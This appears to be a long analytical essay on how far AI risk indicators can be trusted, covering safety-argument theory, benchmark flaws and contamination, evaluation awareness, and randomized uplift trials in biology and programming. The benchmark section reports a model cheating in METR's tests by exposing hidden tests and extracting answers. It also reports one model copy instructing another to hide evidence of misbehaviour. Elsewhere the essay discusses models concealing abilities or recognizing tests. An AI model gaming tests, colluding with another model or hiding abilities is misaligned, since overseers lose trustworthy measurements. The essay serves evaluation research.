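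Bloomfield and Littlewood show why more evidence of one kind eventually stops helping. If the software handles 4,603 test demands without a failure, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the tests resemble real operation. If the engineer is only 99% sure of that, and pessimistically treats the claim as false whenever the assumption is, the doubt can be as high as

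$$0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \approx 0.02.$$

More tests can shrink the first term towards zero, but they don't reduce the 1% of doubt about the assumption. A second leg that rests on a different assumption can reduce it. If two legs each left 10% doubt and were independent, together they would leave 1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood don't expect independence, though they think a second leg designed to avoid the known weaknesses of the first might, in theory, do even better. They also warn against expecting too much of diversity. A study of measured physical constants, such as the speed of light, found that physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements for more than a century, although many separate groups had worked on them.

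### How much a second leg removes

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked out a full model of one such argument. One leg is testing. The other is verification, a logical check that the program matches its specification. The model has six variables:

- the system's true failure rate
- whether the specification is correct
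- whether the oracle is correct (the oracle is whatever decides if each test output is right)
- the result of the verification
- the result of the tests
- whether the assessor accepts the claim, which is that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands.

The results assume, pessimistically, that any program passes verification against a wrong specification and that a wrong oracle never detects a failure. Doubts about the specification and the oracle are also likely to be correlated, as they would be if the same misunderstanding of the system's job had led to both.

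In the favourable case, verification alone and testing alone each leave a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. Littlewood and Wright describe the link between the two errors in this case as positive, but the probabilities they print, which do reproduce their results, make it negative. The specification and the oracle are both wrong with a probability of 10%, whereas independence would give 17.5% (0.35 × 0.5). With a positive link of the same size, their formula leaves a doubt of about 9%, so the second leg removes roughly a quarter of the doubt instead of nearly two thirds. Another of their examples, which does have a positive link, shows a similarly modest gain, with verification leaving 12%, testing 7.4% and both together 6.2%.

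### How good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which adding a favourable second leg lowers confidence in the claim. The assessor starts 80% confident. On its own, a successful verification would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. Both together raise it to only 96.7%, which is less than the tests alone.

By the paper's figures, only 34 of 100,000 imaginary systems would have a wrong specification, and 33 of those would also have a wrong oracle. About 78,200 of the 100,000 would pass all the tests. About 29 of those would break the claim, nearly all because a faulty oracle missed their failures. The remaining doubt about a system that passes is therefore small, about 0.04%.

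Now the verification removes every faulty system whose specification is correct. That is more than 77,000 systems, nearly all of them good enough for the claim because they fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The 29 bad systems remain because their specifications are wrong, and any program passes against a wrong specification. About 880 systems are left, including those 29, so the doubt about the claim is 3.3%.

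Littlewood and Wright explain the effect by the link between doubt about the oracle and doubt about the specification. A long run of tests without failures makes the assessor slightly more suspicious of the oracle, and therefore of the specification, which undermines the verification. In this example, the tests raise the doubt about the specification only from 0.034% to 0.042%, and adding the verification raises it to 3.7%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the verification result, which is easier to get with a wrong specification than with a good program.

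They say that some of the numbers, such as the near certainty that the specification is correct, are unlikely to match what real experts believe, and that their examples show what might happen. They also found no case where adding tests to a successful verification lowered confidence.

In another example from the same model, which needs only one leg, an assessor's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. Such a long run could mean that the system is good or that the oracle misses failures, and in this example the second explanation gains more. The probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%.

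### When all the unlike indicators are quiet

When AI indicators are quiet, likewise, either there is no danger or something is keeping the indicators from detecting it. Littlewood and Wright modelled software testing, not AI monitoring, so any conclusion here about AI monitoring is an inference from their work.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and uses three unlike indicators to check. Each misses 30% of dangers, independently of the others, and none gives false alarms. If all three are quiet, the chance of danger falls to 0.7%. But if there is also a 5% chance that a real danger comes with a common flaw that keeps all three quiet, perhaps because the model conceals the ability wherever people might notice it, the chance of danger falls only to 1.9%. More indicators with the same flaw can't bring it below 1.2%, however many are added. The 5% chance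 limits the evidence in the same way as Bloomfield and Littlewood's 1% doubt about the assumption.

In that example, silence is still reassuring. It can become alarming if harmless models usually set off at least one indicator. If 15 independent indicators each give a false alarm for 20% of harmless models, all 15 stay quiet for only 3.5% of harmless models. If all 15 also stay quiet for 5% of dangerous models, complete silence raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 26%. This assumes that the flaw silencing the indicators comes with the danger, as concealment by a capable model might. If the same flaw silenced the indicators just as often for harmless models, complete silence would lower the chance that the model is dangerous.

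A watcher can sometimes find out which explanation is right by testing the indicators. Bovens and Hartmann list calibration, which checks a doubtful instrument against more reliable ones, as one way to get more out of unreliable sources. An AI laboratory could take a model that it knows to have a dangerous ability, train it to hide the ability, and see whether the benchmark or the expert panel still detects it. If they miss it, their failure to find the ability in the next model is weak evidence that it is absent. Detecting it would show that they can find that ability in that model, though a more capable one might hide it better.

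## Benchmarks: what they assume and how many can fail together

Training a model to hide an ability tests a benchmark for one possible flaw, but a score can mislead in several other ways. *Validity*, a chapter in Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, explains that people rarely care about the particular questions in a benchmark. They treat 430 correct answers out of 500 as evidence of an underlying property, such as reasoning ability or safety. Adding questions gives a more precise estimate of how well the model answers questions of that kind, but doesn't help establish that those answers reflect the underlying property.

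A benchmark score can warn correctly only if the tasks resemble the real ones, the model does its best, the scoring is sound, the model has not seen the questions before, and the designers foresaw the danger. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) read the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker. They rated all 26 as carrying a significant risk of this in at least one respect.

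### Tasks that resemble real work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a fix. Automated tests that the model cannot see determine whether the fix passes.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. Across all the tasks, their approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work, because they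 had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the fix after feedback.

The tasks are also small. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, about 90% of them are fixes that an experienced engineer could make in under an hour. A benchmark like this can raise a false alarm about AI's ability to do messy real work, or miss an ability that appears only in long projects.

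Benchmark labels can suggest broader abilities than the tasks test. Reuel (2025), in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, objects that developers present GPQA, 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning". She also notes that the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses a systemic risk, so interpreting a score too broadly can have legal consequences.

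### A model at its best

The score also depends on the tools and instructions that testers give the model. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that in February 2026 it improved its software for running the benchmark and changed the limits on how much text a model could process. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, although the models had not changed. Anyone relying on the earlier scores had underestimated the models, and someone who wants to misuse a model can keep improving the set-up after the model is released.

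A model might also improve by itself through repeated attempts at a task. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that pre-release tests would then not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Epoch looks for this by having models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and has so far found little or no improvement.

### Flawed questions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests required a particular function name, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

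That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500, or 16%. This already exceeds Epoch's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. A model that failed only the 82 flawed problems would have scored about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Scores near the top of the scale were therefore weak evidence of what the models could not do.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It later audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks take their tasks from the history of real software projects, where programmers write tests to check one specific change, not to accept every correct solution. Anyone who had used the two as separate indicators would have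 had a common-cause failure.

Errors in SWE-bench Pro can raise scores as well as lower them. The best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass.

Benchmarks written by experts can contain errors too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote specially for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the institute corrected 135 problems and removed another 12 in June 2026, together 42% of the set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the model rankings broadly similar. The errors had therefore made the models look weaker than they were, so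 a warning indicator based on the earlier scores could have failed to trigger when it should have.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

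The estimate depends mostly on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a weakness. Counting an attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with software engineering when it found a loophole. Discarding the attempts leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative at this level. METR regards none of the three figures as robust, and its tasks do not give reliable measurements anywhere near 270 hours.

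Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. An alarm set at 40 hours would not have gone off under METR's standard treatment, but would have under either of the others. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Those scores are a limited check, because a model that cheats in METR's tests may also cheat in others.

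### Questions the model has seen, and tests that run out

In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI also checked whether models had seen the benchmark's problems in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. The Google model could do this when given only a task's identification number.

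Seeing a benchmark's questions during training raises a model's score, and flawed tests can add to the effect. If a test demands a function name that the description omits, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that has to work the problem out. Exposure to the questions also affects several companies together, since many of them train on the same public code. If all their models had seen the questions, comparing the models would not reveal it.

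Keeping the questions private helps, but secrecy is seldom complete. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, by an earlier count, has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 hardest questions, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 over two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that access helped.

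Even a sound, private benchmark stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning that the best models answer nearly everything correctly. A slightly better model and a far better one then get almost the same score. A harder replacement can separate them, but its scores do not continue the old series, so observers lose the trend just when progress is fast. The best models went most of the way to saturating SWE-bench Pro in eight months, and in August 2026 Epoch AI described METR's time-horizon measure as already saturated.

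### Dangers that nobody wrote a test for

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 (81%) cover only risks defined in advance. A typical one tests a model with a fixed list of prompts known to get around refusals. Another 33 search for new variants of known risks. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety testers mostly ignore, and two look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Only 72 of the 210 specify which risks they leave out.

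Every benchmark is almost certain to miss a danger that no designer foresaw. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such a danger has a difficulty close to 1. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions a case in which one copy of a model tried to instruct another to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had passed this incident and others on to METR, which credits OpenAI's monitoring of internal model use with uncovering incidents. The coding tasks used to estimate the time horizon were not designed to look for this behaviour.

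Even for a known risk, a pass rate is weak evidence of how often harm will occur, yet 79% of the benchmarks use such rates as their main or only measure. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which failed to refuse 4.9% of test requests for hateful content and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a threefold difference. In a collection of real conversations, requests for sexual content were about 40 times as common as requests for hateful content. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests were gives about 7 unrefused requests in every 100,000 for hateful content and about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) This calculation needs data on real use as well as benchmark results.

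### Evaluation awareness

The flaws described so far are mostly specific to one benchmark or a family of benchmarks. Evaluation awareness is a property of the model, so it can affect every test of the model's behaviour, whoever designed it. A model that recognizes a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual, and either would cause a miss. It might also misbehave because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, which would cause a false alarm.

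Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked 12 models which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The newest models from the three companies with closed models did best. These figures are probably an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked directly. The figures also depend on the models having answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

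How often models mention a test unprompted depends heavily on the setting. Li and colleagues cite findings that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Other studies find much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition.

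Models that rarely mention being tested may still recognize a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The share of answers that gave any sign of recognizing a test ranged from 0.17% to 6.1% across the models. Yet all six had an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, and this signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test.

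Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the evidence. In one experiment, strengthening or weakening a model's sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions across models. In another, adding or removing statements about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made it more likely to misbehave. The small effects were found in open models and involve awareness that the models put into words, so they offer little reassurance about the most capable closed models,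 which outsiders cannot examine in the same way.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model said so often that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If later models misbehave much less in tests, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

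### Why agreement among benchmarks proves little

Epoch finds that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even between fields that seem unrelated. This may be because companies work on every field separately for each release, or because some general ability contributes to all the scores. The Stanford chapter explains that correlations alone cannot settle such questions, because different causes can produce the same pattern of scores.

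Correlated scores do not prove that the benchmarks share errors, since sound benchmarks would also rise together if models were improving at everything. But twenty benchmarks that rise together provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

### What benchmarks do best

Benchmarks are usually easy to rerun, so testers can repeat them and correct their mistakes. OpenAI could run o3 on the same problems 64 times, and Epoch could rescore older models after correcting FrontierMath. Benchmarks of AI research are an exception because realistic research uses a lot of computing power.

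Benchmarks also allow direct comparison between models. A wrong answer key lowers every model's score, which probably explains why correcting FrontierMath changed the scores more than the rankings. Epoch combines many benchmarks into an index to detect whether progress has sped up. A constant error matters less for that than for checking whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. Contamination and cheating distort comparisons more, because they differ between models.

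A benchmark's main value to a watcher is that it can give a result before a model's release, when the developer can still hold the model back. Epoch thinks cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably giving warning even before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But a developer deciding whether to release a model has to know what a score means outside the test. For instance, a high score on virology questions does not establish that the model would help a novice in a laboratory. Finding that out takes a trial with people.

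## Randomized trials: does AI help people do the task?

For an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Random assignment tends to spread differences in talent and determination across both groups, so if the groups' results differ by much more than chance would produce, the AI is probably the cause.

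Suppose a novice asks a chatbot for help in a laboratory. The novice succeeds only if they ask the right questions, get correct answers or notice the wrong ones, and can carry out the advice. A benchmark measures how often the model answers correctly, usually on questions written by experts. Treating a high score as a sign of danger therefore assumes that the novice can do the rest. A trial avoids that assumption by measuring whether the person finishes the task. Memorized answers and loopholes in scoring software also matter less when the result is a physical sample that somebody tests.

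A trial depends on different assumptions. The participants have to resemble the people whose success would be dangerous, including in how well they use AI. The control group needs the tools such people would use without AI, usually the internet. Both groups have to follow the rules, and the trial needs enough participants to distinguish a real effect from chance. Trials and benchmarks share the assumption that the model does not hide its abilities. A model may find it harder to recognize a trial than a benchmark, because the questions come from real people over days or weeks, but both methods would miss an ability that it hid from all its users.

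### The largest biology trial

By early 2025, AI companies could no longer argue that their models were safe partly because they scored below experts on biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post for METR by one of the researchers who later tested what this meant in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that developers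 add to block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

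Active Site also published the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Cell culture came closest to significance, and its difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

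Because so few people had finished, the researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74, a loss of about a quarter, to 2.62, and the model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance, but other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

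### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The researchers had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected more uplift than the trial found. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If 6.6% of people finish without AI, doubling the odds raises that to about 12%, and tripling them raises it to about 17%. Someone who treated a non-significant result as an all-clear would therefore miss a doubling nearly two thirds of the time and a tripling more than a quarter of the time.

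The participants who finished all three core tasks also seem to have been a few unusually able people. Participants could start virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished all three tasks. If success at one were independent of success at the other, 2% to 3% of each group would have finished. The actual share was 5% to 7%, so the same people tended to succeed at both. This is again the positive dependence in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, with differences in people's ability in place of differences in the difficulty of software inputs. An average over 153 students is therefore only weak evidence about what one talented and determined person could do.

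An earlier pilot had the opposite problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a routine task with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, a random split would still put at least three of the four in the AI group about 26% of the time.

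Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy for the purpose, although the expert help they gave people who got stuck also made it easier. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. Active Site's core tasks came close to that, but almost nobody could complete them with AI either. A trial is most sensitive when the task's difficulty lies between what people can do alone and what they can do with AI, and the designers have to guess that level before they have any results. Both teams also measured the separate steps, which makes a wrong guess matter less.

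### Why the benchmark and the laboratory disagree

A trial on computers falls between the two. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on hard biology questions and design problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several AI models answered over 17% correctly, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. The paper describes this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where o3 had beaten the virologists, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts without it 22%.

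The evidence for these gains is weaker than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only 47 of the participants, who worked on the long design and coding tasks. The other ten answered the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI from task to task, so the gains on six of the eight benchmarks rest on ten people. The one benchmark without a gain was a long virology exercise, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given participants the key paper for it, which probably left less for AI to contribute, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

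Even so, the trial helps explain where the benefit gets lost. When the model's answer is the final result, a novice can do well by copying it, but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to several models scored 25%. The novices must often have asked poor questions or kept their own answers when the model's were better.

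In Active Site's laboratory, the novices also had to turn the advice into physical work. They got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in molecular cloning the models frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones about as often. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can demonstrate a hand movement. In a preliminary version of the study at Los Alamos, ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

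Hong and colleagues think part of the explanation is who writes the questions. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and have a good chance of noticing a wrong answer, while a novice may not know what to ask next. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

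The trial may also have understated what AI can do for people who use it well. Participants had four hours of training beforehand, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the models. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. This suggests that more use alone would not have helped, but it is little evidence about whether more skilful use would have. According to the METR post, it can take months for people to learn how to use a new model and for other companies to build tools around it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will be able to do with it over that period.

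The models have changed too. Participants got access to the newest ones in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025, when most of the eight weeks had passed. In its post, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used in between are still a fair guide. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still described the evidence for uplift in laboratory work as mixed.

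### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some biosecurity writers object that trials like Active Site's study the wrong people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior army researcher. Someone with partial training might need help with only one or two obstacles, and would know what to ask and when to distrust the answer. If such people benefit from AI earlier than novices do, a trial with undergraduates would detect uplift only after more dangerous users had had it for years.

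The usual reply is that there are far more novices than trained biologists, so even if very few people in either group want to cause mass harm, most of those who do will be novices. How much this matters depends on how far AI help gets them. Novices who can't finish the work add little danger, however many there are, and this is roughly what Active Site found in 2025. But because there are so many novices, even a small increase in their success rate could matter a great deal later. Trials with novices and trials with trained biologists therefore warn of different dangers, and neither can replace the other.

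It isn't certain that experts gain more. According to the 2026 review, uplift may depend on what users already know, and experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. But studies of office work and programming have tended to find that the least experienced workers gain most. Both could be right if AI mainly supplies routine skill in offices and missing specialist knowledge in laboratories, but only trials with trained biologists would settle the question.

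According to METR's post, trials with experts are harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the task is to design something new, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also vary more than novices, so a few very good ones in one group could distort the comparison. One solution is to have each expert do some tasks with AI and similar tasks without it, in random order, and compare that person's results. METR had already used random assignment of tasks in software.

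### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe METR's trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real jobs that needed doing in open-source projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. There were 246 jobs, taking about two hours each. For each one, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI tools. The researchers then calculated

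$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1,$$

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They adjusted for how long each programmer had expected each job to take.

Recorded job times were 19% longer when programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). Before starting, the programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of almost 40%.

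The programmers had reported the time for each job themselves, so their overall impression conflicted with their own records. They were wrong about both the direction and the size of the effect, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks staff how much AI speeds them up.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence that five of them contributed. Several were specific to the setting, where projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers knew them very well. Other trials have found large savings. One found a 56% speedup when people wrote a simple web server, but that is a small exercise of a kind common in AI training data. Studies of real workplaces have found 14–51% more output, measured in lines of code or numbers of changes. AI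 can increase those without anybody getting more done, for instance by writing longer code for the same function. METR avoided this by having the programmers define each job before the coin flip.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, who submitted over 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for the ten returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the 47 new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both results suggest that AI saved time, but they are also compatible with no effect. METR (2026) considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

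Some programmers declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some jobs because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that would take AI two hours but would take him 20 alone. METR does not give the share of jobs held back. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the no-AI condition.

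The coin flip can't correct for this, because it comes after the programmer has chosen which jobs to submit. Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs that would each take 10 hours without AI. For 70 of them AI saves 5% of the time, and for the other 30 it saves 80%. The average time with AI is then

$$0.7 \times 9.5 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.25 \text{ hours},$$

a saving of 27.5%. If the programmer holds back the 30 jobs where AI helps most, the trial estimates a saving of 5%. It would do so however many programmers took part, as long as they all chose in the same way. A larger trial would only make METR more confident in the wrong number.

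A similar bias can arise after tasks are randomly assigned. Some programmers in the trial were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks are the longer ones, the average time without AI will look too short and the estimated time saving will be too small.

METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI was probably speeding up its programmers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, although it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The results are also harder to interpret because some programmers turned in work of different quality with and without AI, and some ran several AI agents at once while working on something else, so they could not easily say how long one job had taken.

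This bias is worse for a warning indicator than a constant error, because the more AI helps, the more people refuse to work without it and the more of the uplift the trial misses. METR runs these trials because faster programming could speed up AI research itself, but the method is least sensitive when the speedup is greatest. A saturated benchmark has a similar weakness.

METR is considering several remedies, including shorter and better-paid experiments, which people may be more willing to tolerate. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop programmers from choosing them but make the trial less realistic than the original. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce the selection of tasks, but more of the keenest AI users would probably refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

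Refusal seems to have caused little trouble in Active Site's trial. Of the 25 people who missed too many sessions, 13 were in the AI group and 12 in the internet group, and only four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. These novices had no habit of using AI in the laboratory to give up, and the researchers paid them by the hour. Biology students who have always used AI in the laboratory might behave more like METR's programmers.

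### What practitioners distrust in their own trials

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials or were running one in the summer of 2025. The interviewees' studies covered biology, cybersecurity, education, law and other fields, and had a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how the developers' own trials go wrong.

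Several of the worries are about whether a trial measures what matters. To keep a study manageable, researchers have to pick one route to a harm and block the others. One interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on untested routes. Active Site, for example, supplied the equipment and materials, so its trial could not show whether AI helps people get them.

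Choosing the control group is also difficult. "Without AI" used to mean an ordinary computer with a search engine, but search engines now give AI answers, and Active Site had to block these for its control group. If researchers allow such tools in the control group because real people have them, the measured uplift shrinks as AI spreads. Another interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. If each year's models raised people's success rate 1.3-fold compared with the previous year's models, a yearly trial of 153 people would probably be too small to distinguish that effect from zero, but the total increase over three years would be 2.2-fold.

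It can also be unclear whether a difference between the groups comes from the AI. In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Participants may also share what they learn with the other group. There is no convincing placebo for an AI model, so people know which group they are in, and their expectations may change how hard they try.

Paskov and colleagues list nine threats and rate only one as wholly unique to AI, which is that the model can change during the study. Developers update their models, sometimes without notice. One interviewee found that a model that had run code and installed software for the researchers later refused more of their requests, although its name had not changed. If a model changes between one participant and the next, the two receive different treatments. Active Site deliberately added new models for everyone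 in the AI group during its trial, so its comparison stayed fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models.

The remaining worry is that the results may not apply to other people or at other times. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different. People are also getting better at using AI, and an interviewee thought that a complete beginner who gained little from it today might succeed after six months of practice. Outsiders often can't judge how much these problems matter, because developers publish few details of their trials. One interviewee complained that company reports often left it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice test.

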